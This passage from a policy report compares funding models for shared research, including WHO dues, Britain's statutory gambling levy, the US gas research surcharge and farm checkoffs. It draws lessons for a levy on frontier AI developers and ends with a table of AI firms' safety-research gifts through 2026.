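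A UN accounting rule made arrears more damaging. The UN had to credit unspent budget money against members' future dues, even if the money was unspent because members had never paid it. Late payment in one year could therefore reduce the UN's income in the next. Onmanorama (2026) reported that the General Assembly, faced with record arrears, agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns unspent funds only when it has the cash.

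Losing a vote is a weak penalty, though it seems to influence some countries. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* reports that Iran, which owed $3.29 million, avoided suspension in May 2026 by paying enough of its debt. Nine other countries, including Afghanistan, Sudan and Yemen, had already lost their votes and not recovered them. Several are poor or at war, so they may be unable to pay rather than unwilling. The United States will lose its vote in May 2027 if it does not pay about $280 million, but that threat gives little incentive to a government that wants to leave the World Health Organization.

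WHO's constitution has no provision for withdrawal. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on condition that it gave a year's notice and met its financial obligations. The United States has not paid, so WHO's lawyers still treat it as a member, and its debts may continue to grow. WHO has a legal claim to the money but no practical way to collect it.

Past debtors have also received generous terms. Seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave WHO in 1949 and 1950, and it listed them as "inactive members". When they came back a few years later, WHO accepted a fraction of what they owed. This restored its membership, but other governments could see that the seven had paid less than if they had stayed.

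### Whether more dues mean more money

Dues raise only a small part of what governments and foundations are willing to give. WHO received $2.6 billion in voluntary contributions in 2025, more than four times the dues it charged. Gavi, which funds vaccines, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria rely on periodic rounds of pledges and raise far more than WHO collects in dues. Their funding is still insecure. Both recently fell short of their fundraising targets and had to reduce their plans.

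Voluntary funding probably appeals to donors in part because they can earmark it, so a government can show its voters which clinics or vaccines it paid for. Earmarking also makes the money hard for WHO to manage. If WHO could accept only dues, its budget would be more balanced but might be much smaller.

A rise in dues might crowd out some of these donations. WHO argues that dues instead help it attract voluntary money, by paying for the staff and systems that donors' projects need. The recent figures can't settle this, because both increases took effect at about the time of the American withdrawal and wider cuts in foreign aid, which are more obvious explanations for a fall in donations than the higher dues.

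### Governments as payers and firms as payers

WHO's trouble collecting dues is a poor guide to how well a national levy on developers would work, because a state can force firms to pay, a power that no one has over states. If a levy collected only 70 per cent of what a handful of large, well-known companies owed, that would be a failure of ordinary tax collection.

The history of WHO's dues is more relevant to how a government would set the rate. The largest payers kept dues low for decades without breaking any rule. Developers could try the same by lobbying legislators to set a low rate or leave it unchanged while the industry grew. A levy set as a fixed sum would be especially easy to erode this way, whereas one set as a share of a growing quantity would rise without a new vote, as China's dues did.

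An international levy would bring back the problem of collection, because although each government could force its own developers to pay, no one could force that government to pass the money on.

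## British gambling operators: from donations to a statutory levy

British gambling companies fund research into the harm gambling causes. Until 2025 each company chose how much to give, and since then a statutory levy has set the amount. The companies compete with each other and a few are much larger than the rest, so they resemble frontier AI developers more closely than governments do. Their money also pays for preventing and treating gambling problems, and only about a fifth of it goes to research.

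### A duty to give any amount

The Gambling Act 2005 allowed ministers to charge every licensed gambling operator a levy, but no government did so for almost twenty years. Instead, operators had to make a yearly donation as a condition of their licence. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, had no power to set the amount, as the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) explains in its *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy* (2023). These donations were pledges in the sense used here, except that every operator had to give something.

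Before the statutory levy, a gambling operator could donate almost nothing. SBC News' *GambleAware publishes first RET contributions ahead of statutory levy change* (2024) lists donations to GambleAware of £7 from a games studio and £10 from a bookmaker. GambleAware was a charity that received most of the industry's donations and used them to commission treatment, public campaigns and research from other organisations.

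In 2018 the Commission concluded that the system was inadequate. Donations were uncoordinated, and some went to bodies with no clear link to gambling harm. From January 2020 the Commission therefore counted only donations to organisations on an approved list, but operators could still choose which of them to fund and how much to give.

### The promise to give 1 per cent

In July 2019, after meetings with the culture secretary, five large operators promised to raise their donations from 0.1 to 1 per cent of *gross gambling yield* (GGY) over four years. GGY is the money customers stake minus the winnings paid out. An operator with a GGY of £500 million would go from giving £500,000 a year to £5 million. Mergers later reduced the five firms to four. GambleAware dates the promise to 2020, when the firms committed £100 million of the money to treatment. It has given the starting rate as both 0.1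 and 0.25 per cent.

The table adds up quarterly figures from the Gambling Commission's *List of organisations for operator contributions*.

| Year (April to March) | To GambleAware (£ million) | To other approved bodies (£ million) | Total (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | 19.7 | 5.9 | 25.6 |
| 2021/22 | 34.7 | 5.0 | 39.7 |
| 2022/23 | 46.6 | 7.0 | 53.6 |
| 2023/24 | 50.3 | 7.7 | 58.0 |
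| 2024/25 | 24.3 | 12.1 | 36.4 |

GambleAware's own figures are slightly lower. It counted £46.5 million in 2022/23, with 92 per cent from the four largest operators, and £49.5 million in 2023/24, with 94 per cent from the same four.

Those four firms gave GambleAware £46.6 million in 2023/24, at least 80 per cent of all donations that year. If this was 1 per cent of their GGY, as they had promised, their GGY was about £4.7 billion. The whole industry's GGY was £15.1 billion a year earlier, so the four firms had only about a third of the business. The rest of the industry gave about a tenth of a penny for each pound of GGY.

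In the earlier example with unequal developers, the largest firm also paid for all the research, because it gained the most from it. The largest gambling operators probably had a different motive. They were the firms that ministers called to meetings, and they had the most to lose from stricter rules.

### Why ministers chose a levy anyway

In an April 2023 white paper, the government announced that it would introduce a levy. By then the amount of money was no longer its main complaint. DCMS acknowledged that donations had grown from around £10 million in 2019 to around £50 million in 2023. The industry's trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, had also offered to extend the promise to its other members, with online firms paying 1 per cent of gross gambling yield (GGY) and land-based casinos 0.4 per cent.

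One of the government's reasons for the statutory levy was fairness between operators. In the *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), DCMS said that many operators did "not pay their fair share".

Donations were also hard to plan around. In 2022/23, charities received £0.7 million between July and September and £36.5 million between January and March. A charity that wanted to hire therapists or fund a three-year study could not know in the autumn how much money it would have by spring, and a merger or policy change at one large donor could alter total donations.

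DCMS put most weight on independence. GambleAware insisted that the industry had no influence over its work, but others did not want to depend on the industry's goodwill. NHS England had been taking £1.2 million a year from GambleAware for its specialist clinics and stopped in April 2022 because the money came from voluntary donations. Many universities were reluctant to accept industry donations because of their conflict-of-interest rules. A levy could improve the research even without raising more money, because some of the best-placed researchers would not take donations. Economic theory usually leaves out this benefit because it treats a pound as buying the same research whoever pays it.

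### Rates, objections and replies

The levy came into force in April 2025. DCMS's *Statutory gambling levy* sets out the rates, which apply to the previous year's GGY.

| Type of licence | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Land-based casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres and on-course bookmakers | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and gaming machine suppliers | 0.1% |
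| Lotteries run for good causes | 0.1% of what remains after prizes and donations |

Operators pay the levy by 1 October each year, and one that refuses can lose its licence. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) expected the levy to raise between £90 million and £100 million a year, but it raised just under £120 million in its first year.

Industry respondents mostly opposed the way DCMS first proposed to charge the levy. Only 24 per cent supported it, compared with 60 per cent of public health bodies and treatment providers. Some operators complained of double taxation, because a casino needs a separate licence for its gaming machines. In response, DCMS cut the rate on machine licences to 0.1 per cent. Lottery operators wanted an exemption like the one the National Lottery has under its own legislation, but the 2005 Act required ministers to charge every licence holder, so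 DCMS gave lottery operators the lowest rate.

The four largest operators raised a more serious objection, that DCMS's proposal penalised them for having been generous. They would have paid 1 per cent from the start, while other online operators began at 0.5 per cent and reached 1 per cent two years later. DCMS accepted that this might be unfair and charged all holders of the same licence the same rate from the first year. If it had kept the proposal, firms in other industries would have had a reason to keep their donations low whenever a levy seemed possible.

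Public health groups objected that land-based gambling also causes serious harm and did not deserve a lower levy rate. They wanted the operators that do the most harm to pay the most. DCMS replied that nobody could yet say what share of the harm each product causes. It kept the lower rates because problem gambling is more common with online products and land-based businesses have higher running costs.

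DCMS also proposed exempting operators with a GGY below £500,000. Critics said this threshold was too high and would create loopholes, and DCMS lowered it so that only operators owing less than £10 are exempt.

Several respondents asked how the government had arrived at £90 million to £100 million. DCMS said it had looked at what similar services cost in other areas of health, and admitted that it lacked the evidence to calculate precisely how much was needed. Anyone setting a levy on AI developers would face the same difficulty. DCMS will review the British levy within five years.

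### Money for research

Half of the levy goes to treatment, 30 per cent to prevention and 20 per cent to research. The research share is at the top of the 10 to 20 per cent range that DCMS suggested in its consultation.

Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together Britain's public research councils. Ministers set the total and UKRI chooses the projects after peer review. The gambling companies that pay the levy have no say in either decision. UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* puts the levy's research budget for 2025–26 at £22.1 million, including the Gambling Commission's smaller share.

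The amount that research received under the old system is harder to establish. The research councils awarded about £2 million of public money for gambling research between 2019 and 2023. A further £19 million came from *regulatory settlements* between 2019 and 2022. These are payments that operators make in place of a fine when the Commission finds that they have broken its rules. Much of the research budget therefore depended on how often operators were found to have broken the rules, and DCMS blamed this uncertainty for the lack of a coherent research strategy.

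The levy now provides more for research in one year than settlements did in about three years. This comparison overstates the increase, because GambleAware and other charities also spent some of their donations on research. The University of Liverpool, the only university on the Commission's list, received about £640,000 from operators in 2024/25.

UKRI has used the money for 32 short evidence reviews, 19 research partnerships, four policy fellowships and a coordination centre led by four universities. Its largest competition, described in *Gambling harms research grants*, opened in September 2026 and offers £18 million, with up to £2 million per project. Applications close on 8 December 2026, so it is too early to judge whether levy-funded research is better than the research donations paid for.

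Some researchers doubt that UKRI has kept the industry at a distance. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* reported fierce criticism of UKRI's call for applications for the coordination centre. The call required applicants to form partnerships with organisations outside universities and named industry as a possible partner. Operators could no longer withhold money once payment was compulsory, but the critics feared that the industry could regain influence through the projects.

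### How much the levy added

The levy raised about twice as much as operators donated in 2023/24, the best year for donations, more than three times as much as in 2024/25, and about twelve times as much as in 2019. These comparisons don't measure the effect of making payment compulsory, because operators had reason to expect a levy in all of those years.

The legal power to impose a levy had existed since 2005, but donations were still only around £10 million in 2019, so the power alone had not led operators to give generously. Donations rose after ministers began to take an interest. The government considered the funding system in 2018, the largest operators made their promise after meeting the culture secretary in 2019, and the trade body made its wider offer while the government was reviewing the Gambling Act.

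This timing suggests that the threat of a levy raised donations, but other pressures could have had the same effect. Gambling companies also faced public criticism and other possible restrictions, including a limit on stakes in online slots. They may have given more to improve their overall reputation.

Donations rose again in 2023/24, after the government had decided to impose a levy and giving could no longer prevent it. The four largest firms may have wanted to keep their promise, or may have hoped to influence the levy's rates, which were still open to consultation. The promise expired in March 2024. DCMS told operators to maintain their donations until the levy began, yet the total fell by 37 per cent in 2024/25 and GambleAware's share of it fell by half. By then the operators were no longer bound by the promise and no longer had the incentive, so the figures cannot show which had mattered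 more.

The trade body's offer is a better baseline for judging what the levy added. In 2023 DCMS proposed levy rates close to those in the offer, and the Commission estimated that they would raise £84 million a year. The trade body's members made up 90 per cent of the industry, so the offer might have raised about £76 million, roughly four-fifths of what DCMS expected from the final rates. Much of the extra money might therefore have come without a levy if operators had kept their promises after ministers stopped threatening one. The fall in 2024/25 gives some reason to doubt that they would have.

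The levy replaced donations. The Commission abolished the duty to donate on 31 March 2025, and charities that receive levy money for prevention must stop accepting money directly from the industry. The net gain compared with 2023/24 was therefore about £62 million. This case can't be used to measure how much a levy reduces voluntary donations, because the government ended the old donations itself.

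### The cost of changing systems

Operators no longer had to donate after March 2025, but the first levy payments were not due until October, and the new grants for prevention charities began only in April 2026. GambleAware had asked in 2023 for a quick change so that donations would not fall in the meantime. Its total income dropped from £86.5 million in 2023/24 to £29.7 million in 2024/25, according to SBC News (2026), partly because it received much less from regulatory settlements.

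The levy ended the need for GambleAware, which had long campaigned for one. Murray (2025), a DCMS minister, told Parliament that GambleAware's commissioning work ended as the new grants began. The Commission had given it £33.5 million from settlements in 2023/24 to help keep services running during the change. GamCare, the charity that runs the national gambling helpline, built up its own reserve of £16 million (SBC News, *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition*, 2026).

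Smaller charities had less protection. The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), which distributes the prevention money in England, accepted applications for just over three weeks in early 2026. It turned down the EPIC Restart Foundation, which supports people recovering from gambling addiction and had received £90,000 in donations in 2024/25. In late March, days before the old funding ended, DCMS set up a three-month fund for charities that had lost their industry money and failed to win a grant (Civil Society, *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m*, 2026).

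In November 2026 OHID added seven bodies to its list, bringing the total to 40 (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). They include Gambling with Lives, which supports families bereaved by gambling-related suicide, and Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling sites. Before the levy, donors spread their money over many small organisations without having to compare them. Now a public body has to decide which of them deserve public money, and some that operators had supported get none.

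### Gambling operators and frontier developers

Frontier developers may respond to the threat of a levy much as the gambling operators did. In both industries, a few large firms attract most of the political attention, and government goodwill is one of the main benefits a firm gets from donating. If developers follow the same pattern, the largest would give more while ministers were deciding, smaller ones would do little, and the increase might not outlast the threat. Some AI researchers may also refuse developers' money for the same reasons that universities refused gambling money.

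A levy was unusually easy to introduce for gambling. The Gambling Commission already licensed every operator and collected figures on operators' gross gambling yield (GGY), so it had a basis for calculating the levy and a way to penalise operators that refused to pay. A company needs a licence to serve customers in Great Britain, so it cannot escape the levy by moving its offices abroad. Governments would have to create much of this licensing and reporting system for AI before they could charge a levy.

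AI developers also have more use for safety research than gambling operators have for studies of gambling harm. Those studies do little to improve a betting website, and their findings may lead to rules that reduce its profits. Developers use safety research in their products and do much of it themselves, so they would probably give more than gambling operators without the threat of a levy. A levy could also displace valuable work inside their laboratories. An independent body would find that work harder to replace than gambling research, because much AI safety research requires access to the developers' most advanced models.

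Ministers could impose the gambling levy through regulations under an Act Parliament had passed two decades earlier. AI developers would have less reason to fear a levy that needed a new law, especially if they thought they could persuade legislators to reject it.

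## Gas and farm research: levies removed, voted in and voted out

For about 25 years, natural gas customers in the United States paid for shared research through a small surcharge on their gas, until the industry negotiated an end to it. Farmers in several countries pay similar levies, and many can vote to change or abolish them. People who pay a levy may turn against it because others benefit without paying, because they compete with firms that don't pay, or because they doubt that the research is worth the money. Extending the levy to everyone who benefits would address the first two complaints, but not doubts about the value of the research.

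### The gas surcharge

The American gas industry founded the Gas Research Institute (GRI) in 1976, when gas was running short and the federal regulator wanted companies to do more research together. GRI planned the research and paid laboratories and universities to carry it out. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved GRI's programme each year and let pipeline companies add the cost to their prices.

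Colorado's utility regulator challenged this arrangement in court, objecting to charging gas customers for research on appliances, solar heating and synthetic fuels. In *Public Utilities Commission of the State of Colorado v. FERC* (1981), Judge Van Pelt upheld the surcharge because saving gas would protect supplies and keep prices down. The surcharge was then 0.48 cents per thousand cubic feet, or about 60 cents a year for a typical household.

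By 1988 the rate had risen to 1.51 cents. A household using the same amount of gas would have paid about $1.90 a year, and a factory burning 10 billion cubic feet would have paid $151,000. *Funding for Gas Research* (Crow, 1992) put GRI's 1988 budget at $200 million. The surcharge raised more than $3 billion over its lifetime, according to MIT's 2011 study *The Future of Natural Gas*.

Pipelines had little reason to object while their customers had no other supplier. FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997) explains that each pipeline owed GRI a fixed sum every year, whether or not it collected that much from customers. This became a problem in the late 1980s, when customers began to demand discounts. A pipeline that owed $5 million but had to waive the surcharge on 40 per cent of its gas would collect $3 million, and its shareholders would pay the rest. By 1992 two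 pipelines, ANR and United, had resigned from GRI for this reason, and GRI feared that others would follow.

A 1993 settlement protected the pipelines' shareholders at GRI's expense by letting a pipeline take any discount out of the surcharge first and pass on only what was left. If the full price was 30 cents, including a 1.5-cent surcharge, and a customer bargained it down to 29 cents, GRI received half a cent. At any price below 28.5 cents, GRI received nothing. Customers with no other supplier got no discount, so they paid a growing share of the cost of research that benefited everyone.

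### A compulsory alternative that the industry refused

In 1997 FERC held a public conference on how to fund gas research. William Hogan, a professor on GRI's board, argued that voluntary funding would fail because of free riding. FERC agreed that the existing system was failing and proposed a permanent surcharge on all gas in interstate pipelines, including pipelines that were not GRI members. Pipelines could not have discounted the surcharge.

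FERC's surcharge would have paid only for "core" research, whose benefits spread widely among gas customers and could not easily be captured by any part of the industry. GRI identified about $90 million of such work a year, including basic research, safety and environmental protection. It put the rest, such as research on gas vehicles and industrial equipment, at $45 million to $70 million, and companies would have chosen whether to fund it. This split closely resembles the one between shared AI safety research and work that mainly improves one developer's product.

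Commissioner Donald Santa supported the consultation but asked why gas needed what would amount to a tax when electricity research had never had a federal surcharge. He also pointed out that GRI's funding dated from an era of price controls and comprehensive regulation, which had ended.

The industry opposed the permanent surcharge and in 1998 negotiated a seven-year transition to voluntary funding. GRI itself had proposed a five-year transition in 1997. The table combines the 1992 budget with the 1997 figure from FERC's *Gas Research Institute; Notice of Annual Application* (1997) and the later amounts from Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998).

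| Year | GRI's approved or agreed funding ($ million) | Terms of the surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 200 | Each pipeline owed a fixed amount |
| 1997 | 170 | Pipelines could discount it |
| 1998 | 164 | Transition begins |
| 1999 | 132 | Core and other research |
| 2000 | 98 | Last year for research outside the core |
| 2001 | 70 | Core research only |
| 2002 to 2004 | 60 a year | Core research only |
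| From 2005 | 0 | Surcharge abolished |

MIT's study attributes the end of the surcharge to competition, state regulators' reluctance to raise prices, and free riders, mainly pipelines that operated only within Texas and did not pay. FERC's proposal would have charged every interstate pipeline the same rate, so none could have undercut another by leaving GRI. The industry still refused it, which suggests that free riding among interstate pipelines was not the main obstacle. Interstate pipelines would still have faced competition from the Texas pipelines and suppliers of other fuels, which FERC's surcharge could not cover.

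GRI's research had also long had critics. A group of industrial gas users had sued over its work on new uses for gas, and in 1989 a court ruled that FERC had not adequately considered whether existing customers would benefit. Factories that already depended on gas had little to gain from research that attracted more buyers. In 1992 the head of the pipelines' trade association said the funding method was only half the problem, because some pipelines also questioned whether GRI spent its money efficiently.

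### The request for a new surcharge

In 2000 GRI combined with an older research body to form the Gas Technology Institute (GTI). Four years later, as the surcharge was about to expire, GTI asked FERC for a new one that would raise $48 million a year for five years. It would cost an estimated 67 cents a year per household (Lorenzetti 2004, *GTI debates*). The American Gas Association and the federal transport department supported the request, but gas producers and large industrial customers opposed it.

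The proposed budget helps explain why the industry split this way. GTI planned to spend $19 million on local distribution and $11 million on long-distance pipelines, but only $7 million on finding and producing gas. The producers complained that past research had neglected supply. However, some opponents, including the national association of state consumer advocates, had no obvious stake in how the money was divided.

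FERC's *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) rejected GTI's request, mainly on legal grounds. GRI had agreed in 1998 that compulsory funding would end, and FERC held that GTI, as GRI's successor, had to keep that agreement. The decision is therefore weak evidence about whether the research was worth funding. FERC also said that GTI had not shown a shortage of private money. GTI already raised about $42 million a year by other means, including some $17 million from local gas distributors.

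FERC also noted that pipeline companies could ask to recover research costs through their own prices, but that none had applied while a surcharge remained possible. The prospect of a levy may have discouraged separate funding. In British gambling, by contrast, donations grew under the threat of a levy. Gas companies could pass the surcharge on to customers, so they had less reason than gambling operators to try to prevent a levy.

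### What the gas research was worth

*How the Gas Research Institute (GRI) Helped Transform the US Natural Gas Industry* (1993) claims that GRI's work produced at least seven dollars of benefit for every dollar spent. It credits the institute with 132 commercial products, processes and techniques, and estimates their total benefit at $11 billion to $132 billion. The account is favourable to GRI and attributes half of the benefits to the institute's own method of choosing projects. The upper estimate is twelve times the lower one, so the seven-to-one ratio is not a precise measure of the return.

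Some of the gas industry's gains came at the expense of electricity and heating oil suppliers. In 1997 the American Gas Association said that gas heated 67 per cent of new homes, mainly because better technology had helped it compete. Householders may have saved money, but the rival suppliers' losses made the gains worth less to the economy as a whole than to the gas industry.

The 1993 estimate could not include the later shale gas boom. *MIT Study on the Future of Natural Gas* (Moniz, 2011) credits GRI and earlier government research with laying a foundation for shale gas through better ways to measure, model and fracture rock. Shale grew from less than 1 per cent of American gas production in 2000 to 20 per cent in 2010, according to the same study. Tax credits and later private investment also contributed, so the surcharge does not account for the whole gain. A company judging GRI in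 1998 would have seen little of this benefit.

No other source fully replaced the surcharge. Moniz told the Senate that total public and joint funding for gas research had fallen well below its peak and covered fewer subjects. A federal programme set up in 2005 spent $50 million a year, but only on exploration and production. GRI's gas industry analysis unit, which companies and policymakers had used widely, closed in 2001. California created its own gas surcharge for research, and CPUC, the state's utility regulator, capped the research budget at $12 million for 2004.

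The kind of research changed as well. In *Newly combined GTI coping with US natural gas industry R&D challenges* (2001), Oil & Gas Journal reported that GTI's chief executive expected companies to prefer applied research that would soon solve a problem or help them respond to a competitor. GTI hoped government agencies would pay for longer-term work. About 70 companies had joined a voluntary programme for medium- and long-term research, so free riding did not end all such support.

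### Electricity research without a surcharge

Electric utilities created the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972 and 1973 to prevent a levy. Congress was considering a federal research agency funded by a tax on electricity bills, and the utilities offered to fund their own institute instead. According to the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*, which draws on 1997 interviews with EPRI managers, members paid dues set by a formula based on their customers, generating capacity and revenue. In return, they could use all of EPRI's results and help direct its work.

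At its peak, EPRI's members owned about 90 per cent of American generating capacity. Few voluntary schemes attract so much of an industry, but EPRI had two unusual advantages. Most utilities had local monopolies, so a discovery that helped one did not take customers from another. Utilities also paid for the research largely with their customers' money. *Deregulation, Restructuring and Changing R&D Paradigms in the US Electric Utility Industry* (Cohen and Sanyal, 2005) describes research under regulation as essentially free of cost and risk for a utility, because it could recover the expense through its prices if the regulator approved.

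Both advantages weakened in the 1990s, when governments began to open electricity markets to competition. A utility now had to consider whether a shared discovery would help a competitor more than itself. Participation in EPRI declined and its budget shrank. Utilities' research spending fell by about 33 per cent between 1993 and 1996, to $476 million, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. GAO's report *Electric Utility Restructuring* found that many utilities had moved from joint and long-term research to private projects with a quick return.

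EPRI responded by letting members choose individual projects. A project went ahead only if enough companies agreed to fund it, and companies that did not pay could not see the results. By 1997 only about 10 per cent of members still supported most or all of the programme.

This made the research more useful to those who paid. In the 1980s, only about 10 per cent of results in some areas came into wide use within three to five years. Managers said that requiring companies to commit money in advance largely solved this problem, which suggests that the old dues had funded some work of little value to members. But the new system favoured projects with early and predictable results, so EPRI reserved about 12 per cent of its budget for strategic research, half of it for long-term or speculative work.

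The change also made the research less public. Any member could previously use any result, but EPRI now kept each result for the companies that had paid for it. Some joint gas research is similarly restricted. On the APGA Research Foundation's *Operational Projects* page, only paying investors can see the projects in a programme on gas operations. Restricting access reduces free riding, but an AI safety consortium that did this would no longer be funding shared safety research.

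The timing of the cuts supports the view that competition was the main cause. Free riding had been possible since EPRI began, but participation fell only when competition approached. MIT (1998) saw a similar pattern in its own research programme for electric utilities, which had more than two dozen members in North America, Europe and elsewhere. Support for joint research weakened significantly only after deregulation bills appeared in the United States.

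However, Cohen and Sanyal compared large utilities in different states between 1989 and 1997 and found that they spent less on research when deregulation was more likely, but more when markets had become more competitive. A company that does not know what rules it will face has a reason to delay research, and once the rules are clear it may need new technology to compete. Part of the decline in the 1990s may therefore have been temporary.

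This finding covers all of the utilities' research spending, so a recovery could have consisted entirely of private projects. The theory of joint research also predicts private projects when firms can use a discovery against each other. Frontier developers already compete, and the electricity record suggests that they would more readily pay for research they can keep to themselves.

### Levies that farmers vote on

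Unlike frontier AI, farming has thousands of producers selling nearly identical products, and one grower's gain hardly affects another's sales. But no single farm can recover the cost of breeding a better wheat variety that every farm can plant. Many governments therefore let producers create a compulsory levy, often by vote. The economist Paul Romer has proposed extending the idea to other industries through investment boards.

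In the United States these levies are called checkoffs. Cattle producers pay $1 for each animal they sell, and soybean growers pay 0.5 per cent of the sale price. Boards of producers, supervised by the Department of Agriculture, decide how to spend the money. Much of it goes to advertising, whose results producers can judge sooner than those of research.

Some checkoffs began with a right to a refund. This makes a levy close to a pledge, except that people contribute unless they ask for their money back. The fund may lose little income if most growers owe too little to bother claiming. But if the largest tenth of growers pay 60 per cent of the levy and all of them claim, the fund loses 60 per cent of its income. American cotton growers voted in 1991 to end refunds. A refundable levy on frontier developers would be especially weak, because every developer would owe enough to make a claim worthwhile.

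The outcome of a levy vote can depend on how organisers count the votes. Suppose 10 large growers each pay $8,000 a year and 90 small ones each pay $200. All the large growers want to keep the levy, but only 30 of the small ones do.

| How the votes count | For the levy | Against the levy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per grower | 40 votes | 60 votes | The levy ends |
| Votes in proportion to payment | $86,000 | $12,000 | The levy continues |

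Weighting votes on a levy by payment gives the most influence to those who bear most of the cost, and with only a handful of AI developers, one or two firms could decide the result. If each firm had one vote instead, several small developers could impose costs on a large one.

A vote to end a levy does not always end it. In 2000 a narrow majority of American pork producers voted to end their checkoff. Many opponents were small farmers who believed it mainly served large producers. The Department of Agriculture first announced that it would end the checkoff, but under a new administration it agreed to keep it as part of a legal settlement.

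Australia's rural research corporations receive levies from producers, and the government generally matches their research spending dollar for dollar, up to 0.5 per cent of the value of the industry's output. For an industry that produces $2 billion of goods a year, that limit would be $10 million, so if growers paid for $15 million of research, the government would add only $10 million.

Matching halves the price of research for farmers as long as their spending is below the limit. Australian wool growers also choose between several levy rates, including zero, in a regular poll that weights votes by the levy each grower has paid. In 2018 they cut the rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent of the value of their wool. A choice of rates lets payers express dissatisfaction without abolishing the levy.

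### Why British growers voted no

In early 2021, British growers voted on whether to continue two levies paid to the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board, a public body that used the money for research, advice and marketing. Horticultural businesses paid 0.5 per cent of their sales, and potato growers paid about £43 per hectare. Potato growers in Lincolnshire had led a campaign for a vote, which the board had to hold if 5 per cent of payers requested it. About 61 per cent of votes in horticulture and 66 per cent in potatoes were against continuing the levy. Ministers did not have to follow the results, but they abolished both levies.

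Free riding is a poor explanation for these votes. A grower who stops donating can still use the research that others fund, but one who votes to abolish a levy expects the research to shrink for everyone. Even a selfish grower would therefore vote to keep the levy if they believed each pound returned several to the farm. Growers might still vote no if they expected others to replace the levy with donations, but that would be a risky assumption in an industry with so many small businesses.

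The campaigners mainly complained that they received too little for their money. The horticulture levy covered crops as different as apples, mushrooms and cut flowers, so a typical project was irrelevant to most of the growers who paid for it. Large businesses could also employ their own advisers. Competition among British growers does not explain the votes well, since all growers above a minimum size paid at the same rate. Foreign growers did not pay the British levy, however, which may have mattered to businesses with narrow profit margins.

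After abolition, growers set up voluntary organisations to continue some of the joint work, but the board closed its potato storage research centre at Sutton Bridge. The votes show that many growers doubted the value of what they were getting, though the research may still have been valuable. Research can take decades to produce benefits, so a grower who is about to retire may reasonably vote against paying for it.

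### High returns and too little research

Published estimates of the return on farm research are usually high. An evaluation that Australia's rural research corporations commissioned in 2010 found that each dollar spent returned about $11 after 25 years. As with the estimate for GRI, the organisations that received the money had an interest in the result. Such estimates also depend on a guess about how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

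The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, was more sceptical in *Rural Research and Development Corporations* (2011). It argued that some of the public money paid for research that farmers would have funded themselves, and recommended gradually halving the limit on matching funds. The government rejected this. The disagreement was about how much research the subsidy added, so evidence of high returns on the research would not have settled it.

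Alston, Gray and Bolek (2012), in *Farmer-Funded R&D*, take high returns on research as a sign that levies are still too low. If another dollar of research would bring several dollars of benefit, farmers and the public would gain from spending more. High returns are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because most studies estimate the average return on past projects. A fund that chose the best projects first could have a high average return and still have few good projects left.

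Producers can have the right incentive to fund research even when consumers receive most of the benefit. Suppose a levy costs $1 per tonne of wheat and pays for research that saves $3 per tonne. If growers bear 40 per cent of any change in cost and buyers bear the rest through prices, growers pay 40 cents and gain $1.20, while buyers pay 60 cents and gain $1.80. Each group gets back three times what it pays, so self-interested growers would support the research whenever its total benefit exceeded its total cost.

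Alston, Freebairn and James (2004), in *Levy-Funded Research Choices by Producers and Society*, show when this agreement fails. If research cuts costs most for the most expensive production, the price may fall by more than many growers save. Growers' share of the benefits is then smaller than their share of the levy, and they choose too little research. Benefits to farmers abroad or to people who do not buy the crop have a similar effect, because neither group helps pay the levy.

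This last problem would be much greater for AI safety research, because a catastrophe could harm billions of people who had bought nothing from the company responsible. Developers voting on a levy's rate would therefore set it too low for the public, like the five developers in the earlier example.

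## What frontier developers have pledged and paid

Frontier developers already give some money, computing power and shares to causes outside their own laboratories, all of it voluntarily. If economic theory describes them well, their gifts to shared safety research should be small, come mostly from a few firms, and tend to go to research that the giver can use. Gifts in kind, such as free computing power, should be common, because they can cost a firm less than they are worth to the recipient. The history of British gambling also suggests that firms will tend to make promises when they are threatened with regulation.

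### Gifts since 2023

The table lists the main gifts and promises from late 2023 to November 2026. The promises by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic cover much more than safety research, which might receive part of the money.

| Date | Giver | Sum | Form | Recipient | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors | $12 million in total | Money | AI Safety Fund | The fund has awarded most of it |
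| 2025 | OpenAI's nonprofit | $950,000 each | Money | UC Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon University | A grants database lists both awards |
| July 2025 | Anthropic and Amazon Web Services | Undisclosed | Computing power | UK Alignment Project | Not confirmed |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) | Money | UK Alignment Project | The project has awarded about as much as it raised |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | UK Alignment Project | Not confirmed |
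| Mid-2026 | OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million across four fields | Money | Not named | Grants not yet final |
| June 2026 | Google DeepMind, Google.org and three other funders | Up to $10 million in total | Money | Researchers studying groups of AI agents | Not confirmed |
| August 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 a project | Credits | Researchers studying open-weight models | Not confirmed |
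| October 2026 | Anthropic | 5% of its shares | Shares | Its own Public Benefit Fund | Needed stockholders' approval |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $2 million | Money | Research network on AI and children | Not confirmed |

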